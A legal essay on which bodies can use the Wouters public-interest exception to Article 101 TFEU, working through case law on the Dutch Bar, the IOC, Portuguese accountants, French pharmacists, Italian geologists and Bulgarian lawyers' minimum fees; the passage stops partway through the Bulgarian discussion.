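# Which bodies may invoke public-interest justification under EU competition law

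## The public-interest exception and who may use it

Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids businesses to coordinate in ways that restrict competition. Since 2002, the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has held that some restrictive rules fall outside this prohibition because they serve a legitimate public interest by necessary and proportionate means. Lawyers usually call this public-interest exception the *Wouters* exception, or the *Wouters* and *Meca-Medina* case law, after the two judgments that established it.

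The Court has never listed the bodies that may rely on the exception. Its two founding cases concerned the Dutch bar, which had statutory rule-making powers, and the International Olympic Committee (IOC), a private organisation. Many kinds of bodies fall between these two and an ordinary cartel, including sports federations, committees set up by ministries, groups of rival firms and voluntary trade associations. The Frontier Model Forum is a voluntary association of AI developers with no known public mandate. Whether it could plead the exception for a restrictive agreement among its members depends on why the Court let the Dutch bar and the IOC rely on it.

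### What Article 101 prohibits and what it exempts

Article 101(1) covers agreements between undertakings, decisions by associations of undertakings, and concerted practices (coordination that stops short of an agreement), if they may affect trade between Member States and have the object or effect of restricting competition. The Treaty's examples include price-fixing, limits on production or technical development, and the sharing of markets or sources of supply. These examples rest on the premise that every business decides its own market conduct independently. Two airlines that agree on their fares between Paris and Rome infringe Article 101(1). The prohibition applies whether or not the parties are dominant, as the European Court of Justice restated in *European Superleague Company* (2023).

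Article 101(3) exempts restrictive agreements that meet four conditions. The agreement must bring economic benefits, give consumers a fair share of them, contain only restrictions indispensable to those benefits, and not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. For example, an agreement between two carmakers to develop a cleaner engine together, and not to work on rival designs meanwhile, might qualify if drivers get a better car and enough other manufacturers remain.

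*Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)* (2026), the European Court of Justice's ruling in the *ROGON* case on German football agents, repeats the definition of an undertaking as any entity that offers goods or services on a market, whatever its legal status and whether or not it seeks a profit. Lawyers in private practice and football clubs that sell tickets are both undertakings. An association of undertakings, such as a trade association of cement makers, brings such operators together and need not do any business itself. If it adopts rules that directly affect how its members do business, those rules can count as a decision under Article 101(1).

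A restriction by object is conduct so harmful by its nature that nobody has to prove its effects, as when competing manufacturers fix a common price. A restriction by effect infringes Article 101(1) only if someone proves its actual or potential harm to competition, as when a professional body's rule against mixed firms keeps a useful combined service off the market. In *LPFP v Autoridade da Concorrência* (2026), a case about Portuguese football clubs that is better known as *CD Tondela*, the European Court of Justice set out the order of analysis. A court first examines the agreement's object by looking at its content, its economic and legal context, and the aims it objectively pursues in relation to competition. It examines effects only if it finds no anticompetitive object. In the Court's settled phrase, it is "not decisive" that the parties also pursued a legitimate aim.

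### Wouters: the Dutch Bar and the accountants

The exception began with two Dutch lawyers who wanted to work alongside accountants. Mr Wouters had become a partner in Arthur Andersen's tax consultancy in 1991 and planned to practise as a lawyer in Rotterdam under the Andersen name. Mr Savelbergh wanted to join a subsidiary of Price Waterhouse. In 1995 the Bar of the Netherlands refused both. Its 1993 regulation on joint practice permitted partnerships with notaries, tax consultants and patent agents but not with accountants, and both firms belonged to groups that included accountants.

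A 1952 law made every registered lawyer in the Netherlands a member of the Bar. Article 28 of that law empowered the Bar's College of Delegates to adopt binding regulations in the interest of the "proper practice of the profession". The Crown could suspend or annul, by royal decree, any regulation that was contrary to law or the public interest. On these facts, the Amsterdam District Court had concluded that competition law did not apply to the Bar at all.

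The European Court of Justice reasoned differently in *Wouters* (*Judgment of the Court*, 2002). It held that lawyers are undertakings because they charge fees and bear the financial risk of their practice. The Bar acted as an association of undertakings when it adopted the 1993 regulation, because only lawyers elected and sat on its governing bodies and the statute did not require its rules to meet specified public-interest criteria. The regulation's ban on partnerships between lawyers and accountants also restricted competition, since business clients often need both for the same matter and could not get them from a single firm. The judges accepted that unlimited mergers with a few giant accountancy firms might leave fewer firms in the market for legal services, but they thought a measure less strict than an absolute ban could have prevented this.

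The Court nevertheless held that not every decision that limits the freedom of action of undertakings falls within the prohibition. The assessment must consider the rule's context and objectives, which here were to protect lawyers' clients and the sound administration of justice, and then whether the restrictive effects are inherent in pursuing those objectives. Dutch lawyers had to remain independent, avoid conflicts of interest and observe strict secrecy. Dutch accountants, who audited and certified accounts for the benefit of third parties, had no comparable duty of secrecy. The Bar "could reasonably have considered" that a lawyer in partnership with accountants would no longer be able to fulfil the duties of the profession. The Court upheld the ban even though some other Member States allowed such partnerships.

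The word "reasonably" made the test easier for the Bar to meet. The Bar already had directives for lawyers in mixed partnerships, which required separate files, separate archives and a register of every document passed to the other profession. A stricter court might have asked why these precautions would not be enough for accountants too, but the judges did not press the point. They also relied on Article 28 when they described the Bar's responsibility for the profession, and they said expressly that the Dutch legal framework had to be taken into account. *Wouters* therefore leaves open whether the statute was a condition of the exception or merely part of the context in which the Court judged this particular rule, and most of the later dispute is about that question.

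### Meca-Medina: the same reasoning for a private body

Four years later the Court applied *Wouters* to an organisation whose authority did not come from any Member State's legislation. David Meca-Medina and Igor Majcen, two long-distance swimmers, finished first and second in a World Cup event in Brazil in January 1999 and then tested positive for the anabolic substance nandrolone. The IOC's anti-doping rules, which the international swimming federation implemented, set the limit at 2 nanograms per millilitre of urine. Meca-Medina had 9.7 and Majcen 3.9, and the federation suspended them for four years. A sports arbitration court cut the suspension to two years after experiments indicated that the body can naturally exceed the limit when a person has eaten certain foods, such as boar meat.

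The swimmers complained to the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, that the limit had no scientific basis and could exclude innocent athletes. The Commission rejected the complaint, and the lower EU court upheld the rejection, holding that doping rules are purely sporting and have nothing to do with competition law.

In *Meca-Medina and Majcen v Commission* (2006), the European Court of Justice set aside the lower court's ruling because the sporting character of a rule does not by itself remove the rule from the Treaty. It still dismissed the swimmers' case. The anti-doping rules served fair competition, equal chances, the health of athletes and the ethical values of sport, and penalties were inherent in any serious ban. The Court added to the *Wouters* formula that the restrictive effects must also be proportionate to the objectives, since an unjustified penalty could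 shut an athlete out of events and so harm competition. The limit for nandrolone met this requirement. Studies from the time put average natural production at one-twentieth of the limit, and the highest value observed was still nearly a third below it. The swimmers had not said where the limit should have been.

In *Meca-Medina*, the swimmers argued that the Commission was wrong to treat the IOC's situation like that of the Dutch Bar. The Court rejected this in one sentence because they had given no details that would allow the argument to be assessed. It therefore did not examine the obvious difference between the two bodies, which is that the Dutch Bar has a statutory power to make rules and the IOC does not. The judgment shows that a private regulator can benefit from the exception, but it gives no reasoned answer to the objection that such a body should not.

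### The test today

The Court gave the exception its present wording in December 2023 and repeated it in both *CD Tondela* and *ROGON*. A restriction escapes Article 101(1) if it passes three steps:

1. It pursues one or more legitimate objectives in the public interest, and those objectives are not in themselves anticompetitive.
2. The specific means are genuinely necessary for that purpose. They must be suitable for attaining the objective, and no measure that is less restrictive of competition may be equally effective.
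3. The restriction that is inherent in those means does not go beyond what is necessary and is not disproportionate to the objective. In particular, it does not eliminate all competition.

The party relying on the exception must prove all of this with "convincing arguments and evidence", as the European Court of Justice put it in *CD Tondela*. The Olympic Committee was in an easier position in 2006, because the swimmers were challenging a Commission decision. They had to show a manifest error, and gaps in their case counted against them. When a body defends its own rules today, gaps in its case count against it instead. The test is also less deferential than in 2002. The means must now be necessary, whereas in *Wouters* it was enough that the Bar could reasonably have thought they were.

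The exception is also available only for restrictions by effect. If an agreement restricts competition by object, the Court regards the harm as too great for the public interest to justify under Article 101(1), and the parties must instead satisfy Article 101(3). The Court said in 2023 that earlier case law had already implied this limit. In the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer's *EU Court of Justice Delineates the Scope of the Wouters Exception*, a commentator who had represented the complainants in a related skating case called the limit "wholly unnecessary", because the gravity of a restriction could have counted in the proportionality assessment. The EU law scholar Steve Weatherill replied that the Court had invented the limit and was pretending that it had always been the law. He seems to be right about the history, but the limit is now settled, and a laudable aim cannot justify a price-fixing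 or market-sharing arrangement under Article 101(1).

The restriction in *Wouters* itself might have been harder to justify under this rule. The two lawyers had argued that the Bar rewrote its regulation in 1991 solely to keep accountants out, which is an argument about object. The judges discussed the ban's adverse effect on competition, then considered the justification without formally classifying the restriction.

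### Three legal positions that are easy to confuse

If a body that adopts restrictive rules is acting as the state, Article 101 does not apply to the rules and the body needs no exception. Under *Wouters*, a professional association's rules remain state measures when the Member State that granted it regulatory powers defines the public-interest criteria and essential principles that the rules must respect, and keeps the final decision for itself. The European Court of Justice restated the point in *ROGON*, with a public-authority test drawn from earlier rulings, including those on Italian road haulage (2014) and Lithuanian notaries (2024). The Member State is still answerable, because it may not let the body deprive the competition rules of practical effect.

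If the state has not kept that much control, the body is acting as an association of undertakings. Article 101(1) applies to its rules, and it may plead the public-interest exception. The Dutch Bar was in this position despite its statute. A full statutory mandate under effective state control removes the need for the exception, although people often assume that a statutory mandate is what makes the exception available. A partial mandate, such as the Dutch Bar's, leaves the body inside Article 101 and may or may not help it establish its justification. The classification depends on the act, so the same federation may exercise public power when it adopts one set of rules and act as an association of undertakings when it adopts another.

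Other firms can rely only on Article 101(3), either because their agreement restricts competition by object or because they cannot meet the conditions of the public-interest exception. A defendant may try both routes, but Article 101(3) is harder to satisfy. Its conditions include a demonstrable benefit for users, and in the sports cases of 2023 the Court required proof of a positive effect on each category of user, from amateur clubs to television viewers. As the Wolters Kluwer commentary points out, this is far more demanding than a general proportionality test. For example, a manufacturer that joins a cartel to protect public health must show under Article 101(3) how buyers of the product benefit, whereas under the exception a benefit to the public at large could be enough.

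### Who qualifies: the rival readings

Commentators have disagreed about which bodies may use the test since the first months after *Wouters*, though they mostly accept its wording.

In 2002, Giorgio Monti read *Wouters* as opening competition law to public policy, on the model of the EU's free-movement rules. Those rules allow a restriction on trade in goods or services between Member States if it serves an overriding public purpose, such as consumer protection, and is proportionate to it. The judgment gives this reading some direct support. The two lawyers had also relied on the freedom to provide services, and the European Court of Justice answered that, if that freedom applied, the same reasons would justify the ban. The later language of suitability, necessity and proportionality also comes from free-movement law. On Monti's reading, the body's legal status should not matter much. A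 voluntary association could plead the exception like anyone else, and the outcome would depend on the quality of its objective and how well its means fit that objective.

So broad an exception is risky in practice because companies are not generally guardians of the public interest, and a public-interest justification may cover a commercial purpose. Richard Whish and David Bailey offer a narrower account, which they call "regulatory ancillarity", in their textbook *Competition Law*. It builds on the established idea of an ancillary restraint in commerce. For example, the seller of a business may promise not to compete with the buyer for a while, because the sale, which is itself harmless, would not work without that promise. Whish and Bailey apply the same idea to regulation. On their account, the ban on partnerships with accountants was lawful because it was ancillary to the regulatory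 function of giving guarantees to consumers of legal services and securing the sound administration of justice.

On this account, whether a voluntary association can invoke the exception depends on what "regulatory function" means. If the function must rest on a public-law mandate, an association without one cannot invoke the exception, however good its aims. If it is enough to regulate a field in practice, as the Olympic Committee does, an association with established rules and real authority over its members might qualify, but a group of firms that makes a single agreement would not. The second reading fits both *Wouters* and *Meca-Medina*, while the first fits *Wouters* but is hard to reconcile with *Meca-Medina*.

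Janssen and Kloosterhuis make the most developed argument for the strict version in *The Wouters case law, special for a different reason?* (2016), which begins from economics. They argue that most of the accepted justifications respond to a familiar market failure, asymmetric information. A client cannot easily judge the quality of legal advice before buying it, and often cannot judge it afterwards. Clients therefore choose by price, good practitioners cannot recover the cost of providing better advice, and quality falls. Professional rules that prevent this decline benefit consumers in a way that Article 101(3) already recognises, so these justifications do not make *Wouters* special.

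This account does not explain why some of the objectives, such as the sound administration of justice, go beyond the interests of the paying client. Nor does it explain why the Court weighed the benefits under Article 101(1), with a lighter test than Article 101(3) would have required. Janssen and Kloosterhuis attribute both to the role of the legislature. In each of the cases they discuss, public law had assigned the body a regulatory or supervisory task. They describe a balancing act in two stages. The legislature first weighs unrestricted competition against the risks to clients or society, and entrusts the association with a task. The Court can then apply a more marginal review to how the association performs that task, because the legislature, which has democratic authority, has already done part of the weighing. Without a delegation, the first stage has not taken place, so the lighter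 test is not justified.

A voluntary association that argues its rules cure a market failure must therefore do so under Article 101(3), proving consumer benefit and meeting the article's other conditions. This holds even if its argument is sound and its aims are good.

The theory is attractive and explains the judges' deference to the Dutch Bar better than its rivals do, but its consistency depends partly on which cases it includes. Janssen and Kloosterhuis exclude *Meca-Medina* in a footnote because, they say, the Court was concerned with the interest of sport itself and not with consumers or the public, which would bring the case closer to the commercial doctrine of ancillary restraints. This is hard to reconcile with the judgment. The European Court of Justice quoted the central paragraph of *Wouters* as its legal basis and counted athletes' health among the objectives of the rules, which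 looks like a public interest on any ordinary understanding. In 2026 the Court was still treating the two judgments as the source of a single exception. Janssen and Kloosterhuis warn against drawing hard conclusions from so few cases, and they wrote seven years before the Court restated the test.

Competition authorities have been as uncertain as the scholars. According to the Wolters Kluwer commentary, the Dutch competition authority did not rule out companies invoking *Wouters* for joint sustainability initiatives, but found the doctrine "still insufficiently clear". The European Commission addressed the same possibility in a footnote to its guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The commentator preferred to reserve the exception for quasi-legislative rules that a body imposes on the members of a profession. The 2023 judgment gave that view some support, because the Court's examples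 were professional and sporting associations.

Only some of the decided cases help to choose between these readings. The most useful are those in which a body without a delegated power invokes the exception and the Court has to respond. If the Court refuses because the body has no mandate, Janssen and Kloosterhuis are right, and so is the strict version of regulatory ancillarity. If it examines objective, necessity and proportionality despite the missing mandate, the law is closer to what Monti described in 2002. A case that a statutory body loses because it stepped outside its statute would also count against Monti's reading, on which the limits of the statute should matter much less than the merits of the rule. Cases that an association loses because its agreement restricted competition by object, or because a milder rule would have worked, are compatible with every reading.

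## Bodies created by statute: Portuguese accountants and French pharmacists

Two professional orders with public tasks given to them by statute have failed to justify their conduct in the EU courts. Such bodies ought to have the easiest claim to the exception, since every reading of *Wouters* covers them in principle. In 2013 the Portuguese accountants' order could not justify its rules on compulsory training. It was carrying out a legal duty, but in a way that shut out competing trainers. In 2014 the French pharmacists' order could not justify its campaign against discounts and against chains of medical laboratories, which went beyond what French law required of it.

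### The accountants' training rules

Chartered accountants in Portugal had to belong to the Ordem dos Técnicos Oficiais de Contas (OTOC), which had a public-law statute and wide powers over ethics, training and discipline. The law required it to set up compulsory training for its members. In 2007 its board adopted the rules that led to the case. The order, then called a chamber, published them as *Anúncio (extracto) n.o 4539/2007* (Câmara dos Técnicos Oficiais de Contas, 2007).

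The rules measured training in credits, at 1.5 credits an hour. Every accountant needed an average of 35 credits a year, or about 23 hours. Of these, 12 credits (eight hours) had to come from "institutional training", sessions of up to 16 hours on matters such as new legislation and professional ethics. Only the order could provide these sessions. The rest could come from "professional training", longer courses on subjects central to the profession, which outside trainers could also offer. Because the rules treated nearly all training shorter than 16 hours as institutional, a private firm could not offer credits for a one-day course on a tax reform.

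In the preamble, the chamber says it kept short courses to itself because it wanted a space of its own in which to pass on its "institutional message" and mobilise accountants for goals that it alone should define. That explains why it would want to address accountants directly, but has little to do with whether an outside trainer could explain a tax reform competently.

The order's own courses needed no approval, but commercial trainers had to obtain it twice. A firm first had to register by showing that it had managers of good character, suitably qualified teachers, and the capacity and resources to teach. The board had three months to decide. The firm then had to apply for approval of each course at least three months before it started, submitting a detailed programme, the trainers' names and the price of enrolment. It paid a fee at both stages. One of the board's criteria was whether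 the topic was of "manifest interest" to the profession, and the board could waive the registration and approval rules whenever it found a "justified interest". Accountants who attended certain university courses could apply for credits at shorter notice if the university announced the course late, but commercial trainers had no such exception.

The order thus decided how much training accountants had to buy, kept a third of that demand for itself and chose which commercial competitors could supply the rest. It also saw those competitors' programmes and prices months in advance. The journalist Osswald, in *AdC condena OTOC por abuso de posição dominante*, reported a similar objection, that the order regulated the profession but also competed in a market that it had divided up and whose entry it controlled. A regulator in this position may have good reasons to reject a weak course, but it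 stands to gain from any rejection.

In May 2010, after complaints, the Portuguese Competition Authority fined the order €229,300 for infringing Article 101 and abusing a dominant position. On appeal, the Lisbon Commerce Court upheld only the Article 101 finding, according to the Portuguese law firm MLGTS in *Chartered Accountants' Mandatory Training Regulation in breach of Competition Law* (2013). The order appealed again, and the Lisbon Court of Appeal referred four questions to the European Court of Justice.

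### Why a legal duty did not make the rules acts of the state

The Lisbon judges doubted whether competition law could apply to rules that the Portuguese accountants' order had adopted because the law required it to organise training. The European Court of Justice held in *Judgment in Case C-1/12 Ordem dos Técnicos Oficiais de Contas* (2013) that this duty did not take the rules outside Article 101, because they were attributable to the order alone. Portuguese law did not give the state the control that the public-authority test from *Wouters* requires. MLGTS explain that the law left the order wide discretion over the principles, conditions and methods of the training scheme, and set no conditions for outside trainers' access to the market.

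The Portuguese legislature required the order to organise training for accountants, but the order itself decided to reserve part of the market for its own courses. If the statute had required accountants to earn 12 credits from those courses, and a minister had kept the final say over the rules, the decision to close that part of the market would have been Portugal's. A rival trainer would then have had to challenge the state rather than the order. *Anticompetitive behaviour by professional regulators* (Competition Bulletin, 2013) notes that the law even mentioned "providing" compulsory training among the order's tasks. The Court still read this as discretion to make suitable arrangements, not as an obligation to teach the courses itself.

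The order also argued that its rules had no direct effect on the accountants' own business. The Court answered that the order itself sold training in the market that the rules governed. The order's lack of a profit motive there did not matter, since the rules hindered other trainers who were seeking a profit. An association usually infringes Article 101 through rules on how its members compete with one another, but it can also do so in a market where its members are only customers, if it does business there itself.

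### Why the order's justification failed

The Court of Justice found that the compulsory training rules of the Portuguese accountants' order did not have the object of restricting competition, because they aimed to guarantee the quality of accountants' services. The order could therefore invoke the public-interest exception, which covers only rules that restrict competition by effect rather than by object.

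The Court saw harmful effects in both parts of the market. The reserved credits and the 16-hour threshold kept outside trainers away from a significant share of demand, even though the two kinds of training partly overlapped, since a professional course could also cover new legislation. In the part open to competition, the entry criteria were vague, and the order could rule on applications without any review procedure. The three-month notice period also prevented outside trainers from offering courses on current issues. If parliament changed a tax rule in December with effect from January, a commercial trainer that applied at once could not have offered a credited course on it until March. The Court left the Portuguese judges to verify how the market worked in practice.

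The justification then depended on whether these restrictions could reasonably be regarded as necessary to guarantee the quality of accountants' services. The Court accepted that objective and agreed that compulsory training contributed to it, but rejected the restrictions as a means of achieving it. According to MLGTS, it said that excluding competitors from sessions shorter than 16 hours could not "in any event" be necessary. For the longer courses, the order could have monitored quality with clear, transparent and non-discriminatory criteria whose application was open to review.

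The judges reviewed the Portuguese order's rules more closely than they had the Dutch Bar's, and named the milder alternative themselves. The formula still included the word "reasonably", so the difference lay in how they applied it. One likely reason is the order's financial interest, since the reserved credits guaranteed it customers, whereas the Dutch Bar gained no sales from its ban on partnerships with accountants.

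Another possible reason comes from Janssen and Kloosterhuis's theory that the Court reviews lightly what the legislature has already weighed. The Portuguese legislature had decided that accountants must train, but its law did not settle who should train them, so the Court had no earlier democratic judgment on that question to defer to.

Competition Bulletin found the case notable mainly because the Court applied the *Wouters* exception at all. The outcome did not depend on the exception, so the judges could have limited it or distanced themselves from it. They confirmed it instead, though in Competition Bulletin's view its legal basis became no clearer. The judgment is strong evidence that a statutory regulator can invoke the exception for rules it wrote itself, but weak evidence on whether bodies without a statute can do so, because the Court did not need to decide whether a body must have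 a task assigned by law, as the order did.

The order also failed under Article 101(3), because the restrictions were not indispensable and could eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. Its last argument relied on Article 106(2) of the Treaty, which relaxes the competition rules only for businesses that a public authority has entrusted with a service of general economic interest, such as postal delivery to remote areas, and only as far as those rules would obstruct the service. The Court doubted that compulsory training for accountants was such a service, and in any case the restrictions went beyond what the order's task required.

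MLGTS read the judgment as suggesting that professional bodies should separate their regulatory work from their commercial work, much as EU energy law separates running networks from supplying gas and electricity. The Court may not have required that much. A professional order could have met most of the objections to the approval procedure by subjecting its own courses to the same reviewable criteria as everyone else's, but it would still have had to give up the reserved credits or justify them much better.

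The Lisbon Court of Appeal confirmed the infringement. In December 2014 the Constitutional Court rejected the order's last challenge, as the journalist Saraiva (2014) reported in *Técnicos Oficiais de Contas obrigados a mudar regras de formação*. The fine, which the Commerce Court had reduced, became final at €90,000, and the order had to amend the provisions the courts had declared void. The European Court of Justice had objected to the order's control over who could supply compulsory training, not to the training requirement itself.

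The order is now called the Ordem dos Contabilistas Certificados, and a decree-law of December 2023 reworded its statute. The *Relatório do Conselho de Supervisão* (Ordem dos Contabilistas Certificados, 2026) lists binding opinions on the creation of new specialisms among the supervisory council's tasks. Such a council may restrain a self-interested board, but it would not by itself turn the order's rules into acts of the state, because the public-authority test requires the state to keep the power to make the final decision.

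### The pharmacists' order and the laboratory chains

The Ordre national des pharmaciens (ONP) is the professional order of French pharmacists. Under the French Public Health Code, its tasks include helping to promote public health and the quality of care, in particular the safety of pharmacists' professional work. It keeps the register of pharmacists and can discipline members or strike them off. These powers mattered a great deal in medical testing because only specialist pharmacists and doctors could run a laboratory, and more than 70% of laboratory directors were pharmacists.

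Medical testing in France was profitable, and many of the firms were small. The European Commission's *Décision de la Commission du 8.12.2010* (2010) put the French market at more than €6 billion in 2008. The most common tests cost up to two or three times as much as in other Member States, and the 303 largest companies in the sector were more than three times as profitable as the average French business. France had about 3,900 active private laboratories, nearly half of them with a turnover below €1.5 million.

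Chains of laboratories threatened this arrangement. French law limited outsiders to 25% of a laboratory company's capital and barred any such company from holding stakes in more than five laboratories. The largest chain worked within these limits by taking minority stakes in companies that took majority stakes in others. This gave the laboratories capital for better equipment and allowed economies of scale. The chain presented its plans to the order in early 2003, and in April the order issued an unfavourable opinion on grounds of professional ethics.

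Labco, a European laboratory group, complained to the Commission in 2007. The Commission found that the order had tried to impose a minimum price and had obstructed the growth of laboratory chains. The state fixed the prices of reimbursable tests, but the law at the time let laboratories agree discounts in contracts with hospitals and with one another. From 2005 the order prohibited discounts of more than 10%. If the official price of a test was €20, a hospital could lawfully have negotiated a price of €14, but the order's cap required it to pay at least €18.

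The order obstructed the chains in several ways, which the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, later reviewed in *Arrêt dans l'affaire T-90/11 Ordre national des pharmaciens e.a./Commission* (2014). The order systematically chose the interpretation of the law that was least favourable to outside capital, and it opposed company structures that the law permitted. It also demanded documents in breach of French legislation. It refused to treat a change in a laboratory company's structure as effective until the prefect, the state's local representative, had issued a decision and the order had registered the change.

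The Commission concluded that the order had taken these decisions solely to protect the economic interests of the majority of its members, and that neither the *Wouters* exception nor Article 101(3) applied. It found that the infringement lasted from October 2003 to at least October 2009. It imposed a fine of €5 million, which was at least 20% of the order's annual budget, according to Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *L'Ordre devra-t-il payer*.

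The order's president, Isabelle Adenot, answered that the Commission had misread both French law and EU competition law. In Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *L'Ordre dépose un recours*, she said that the order had always sought to guarantee the quality of care and the safety of patients. Her argument has some merit, since a laboratory that competes hard on price might save on staff or equipment, and patients would struggle to notice.

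However, the Commission recorded that the order treated two specialised laboratory groups favourably, which is difficult to explain as protection of patients. Outside companies controlled these groups too, so if outside capital was a danger to patients, the order had just as much reason to oppose it there. But the groups mostly carried out tests that ordinary laboratories did not perform, so they took little business from the order's members. This treatment fits the protection of small laboratories better than the protection of patients.

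### Why the pharmacists could not rely on public health

The order argued before the General Court that it had acted as a public authority, outside the competition rules, and that protecting public health justified its conduct.

The court agreed that the competition rules do not cover the exercise of public power. But the order had no regulatory powers, and at least some of its members were undertakings. It also could not present the disputed conduct as a mere extension of the public authorities' power. The French legislature had set the limits of the protection and left room for some competition. The order had no authority to extend that protection in the interests of a group.

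This reasoning defeats the order's claim to be the state, and it also undermines the public-health justification. The order could speak for public health because the law had given it that task. But the same body of law allowed laboratories to negotiate discounts, so the legislature had already decided that patients' safety did not require a 10% cap. When the order imposed one anyway, it replaced the legislature's judgment with its own. On the discounts, the General Court found that the order had repeatedly exceeded its legal task in order to impose its own economic interpretation of the law. The order therefore could not claim to be pursuing the objective of that task.

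The Dutch Bar was in a stronger position because it had used a statutory power to make rules. The French order had a general health objective but no power to make rules on discounts or to add to the statutory limits on ownership.

The General Court's reasoning leaves a body with a delegated task little room to argue that the public interest requires more than the statute provides. If the order thought the law on discounts was dangerous, it could ask parliament to change it, but it could not change it for its own members and justify the change as protecting public health. A defender of the order might object that this makes national legislation the measure of the public interest. Legislatures overlook risks and can be slow to correct mistakes, and a body of experts might have good evidence that patients need more protection. On Monti's reading, a court ought to examine that evidence on its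 merits.

The judgment therefore counts against Monti's reading, though less heavily than it first seems to. The General Court classified the discount cap as a horizontal price agreement and a restriction by object. Under the Court of Justice's 2023 ruling, the exception would not be available for such an agreement, whatever the order's mandate. The plea would also fail on any theory if the order was protecting its members' incomes, as the Commission found, because the order would then lack a legitimate objective. The limits of the order's legal task matter more for the measures against the chains, where a health argument would have been easier to make.

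The General Court cut the fine by €250,000, to €4.75 million, because the Commission should have treated a government circular as a mitigating circumstance. The circular could have led the order to believe that some changes in a laboratory company required the prefect's approval. In its statement, *Biologie médicale : le Tribunal de l'Union européenne réduit l'amende* (Ordre national des pharmaciens, 2014), the order presented the reduction as putting its breaches into perspective. That reading is generous to the order, since the error concerned one aspect of its measures against the chains and the court upheld everything else. After the judgment, Adenot said that the order had introduced a competition compliance programme (*L'Ordre condamné*, Le Quotidien du Pharmacien, 2014).

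### What the statute was worth to each order

A statutory task helps a professional order mainly at the first step of the test, where it must show a legitimate objective. The accountants' order hardly had to argue that the quality of accounting was a public interest, since the law required it to organise training for that purpose. But the task did not give it immunity from Article 101, because the state had not decided the content of the rules. The task also did not help at the later steps, where the order had to justify barring others from teaching short courses.

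The statute counted against the French pharmacists' order because the order had prohibited conduct that French law permitted, which showed that it had exceeded its mandate. An order that relies on a legal task must therefore expect a court to read all the law around that task, including the parts that leave its members free to compete.

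## Professional bodies that set fees: Italian geologists and Bulgarian lawyers

A professional body's duty to the public most easily conflicts with its members' wish to earn more when it makes rules about prices, such as the French pharmacists' cap on discounts. The European Court of Justice has also considered the fee rules of two other bodies with statutory tasks, the Italian geologists' council and the Bulgarian lawyers' council. In its 2013 ruling on the geologists and its 2017 ruling on the lawyers, the Court left national judges to decide whether the rules were needed to protect clients. In January 2024 it held that the Bulgarian minimum fees could not benefit from the public-interest exception, although the same council was still setting them under the same statutory power.

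### The geologists and the dignity of the profession

A 1963 law required geologists to be on a national register to practise in Italy. Everyone on the register belonged to the National Association of Geologists and elected its governing body, the Consiglio nazionale dei geologi. The council kept the register, enforced the rules of the profession, disciplined members and could determine a fee on request. Of the tasks the law listed, only setting membership charges needed the Ministry of Justice's approval. Under a 1966 law, conduct inconsistent with the integrity or dignity of the profession could lead to a reprimand, suspension for up to a year or removal from the register.

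In July 2006 an Italian decree-law abolished fixed and minimum fees in the liberal professions to give consumers a genuine choice and let them compare offers. Professional bodies had until 1 January 2007 to bring their codes into line. The geologists' council approved its code on 19 December. Article 17 required geologists to comply with the decree-law, but also described the old ministerial fee scales as a "legitimate and objective" reference for working out fees. Under Article 18, every fee had to be commensurate with the scale and difficulty of the task, the technical knowledge and commitment it required, and the dignity of the profession. Article 19 applied similar criteria to bids for public contracts, even where the public authority had lawfully chosen not to use the scale.

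The code set no minimum price and did not expressly forbid geologists from charging less than the ministerial scale. But suppose the scale put a site survey at €5,000 and a geologist with few overheads was willing to do it for €3,000. She could not tell from the code whether €3,000 was beneath the dignity of the profession, and her competitors had helped elect the body that would decide, so she would be safer charging something close to the scale.

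The Italian competition authority used similar reasoning in June 2010, when it found that the association had infringed Article 101 by encouraging its members to apply the scale. It considered that mentioning the decree-law would not make geologists realise they could agree fees freely with clients. It added that "dignity", which the code did not define, might lead them to think the scale was compulsory. The regional administrative court in Lazio upheld the decision in 2011 because of the reference to the scale, but found too little evidence for the point about dignity. Both sides appealed to the Consiglio di Stato, Italy's highest administrative court, which referred the case to the European Court of Justice.

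### What the Court decided and what it left to Italy

In *Consiglio nazionale dei geologi v Autorità garante della concorrenza e del mercato* (2013), the Court of Justice first considered whether the geologists' association had acted as a public authority when it adopted the code. The Court held that it had acted as an association of undertakings, because it was regulating a profession whose practice is an economic activity. It was neither performing a social function based on solidarity, as a compulsory sickness fund might, nor using powers typical of a public authority.

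Because membership was compulsory, the code applied to every geologist in Italy, and the Court relied on this to show that it could affect trade between Member States. The code also counted as a decision under Article 101(1), because it was binding and carried penalties. The Court recalled that even a price recommendation can be such a decision.

The judges then considered the public-interest exception and described the code's objective as giving the final consumers of geologists' services the necessary guarantees. This is close to the objective they had accepted for clients of Dutch Bar members. It is plausible for geologists too, because a homeowner who commissions a survey of an unstable slope may not discover that the work was poor until the slope moves.

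The Court did not decide whether the dignity criterion was necessary for that objective. It said it could not tell from the file, partly because dignity was only one of several criteria and the others were closely linked to the quality of the work. The Consiglio di Stato had to decide whether the code restricted competition and, if so, whether its rules, and the dignity criterion in particular, were necessary to give consumers those guarantees. In doing so, it had to consider the whole national legal framework and how the association applied the code in practice.

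The dignity criterion looks difficult to justify on this test. The difficulty of a task and the knowledge it demands affect the service that a client receives, whereas dignity concerns the standing of the profession. The dignity criterion makes a difference only if it lets the council object to a fee that the other criteria would allow. A fee too low to pay for proper work would already fail the criteria on scale and difficulty, so the council does not need the dignity criterion to object to very low fees that suggest a geologist will cut corners.

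The legal framework was more evenly balanced. The decree-law had abolished minimum fees, so a council that used dignity to bring them back would have undone the legislature's choice, much as the French pharmacists had done with discounts. But the Italian Civil Code required a professional's pay to suit the dignity of the profession, and the geologists could answer that they had only repeated the legislature's words. On Janssen and Kloosterhuis's theory, which ties lighter review to what the legislature has already weighed, the council's position would depend on which of these laws settled the question of low fees. The decree-law seems the better candidate, since it was recent and dealt with minimum fees directly.

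In a similar dispute, Italy's competition authority fined the national lawyers' council €912,536 for conduct that in effect brought back the abolished minimum fees, as the Consiglio di Stato (2020) recounted in a later case between the same parties. A lower court ordered a reduction of the fine, but the Consiglio di Stato restored the full amount in 2016.

### The Bulgarian minimum fees in 2017

The Bulgarian lawyers' council had a much clearer mandate over fees than the Italian geologists' professional body did. Bulgarian law required the fee agreed between a lawyer and client to be "fair and justified" and no lower than the minimum that the Supreme Council of the Legal Profession had set for that type of service. Agreeing a lower fee was a disciplinary offence. If the winner of a case claimed excessive legal costs from the loser, the judge could reduce them, but not below the minimum.

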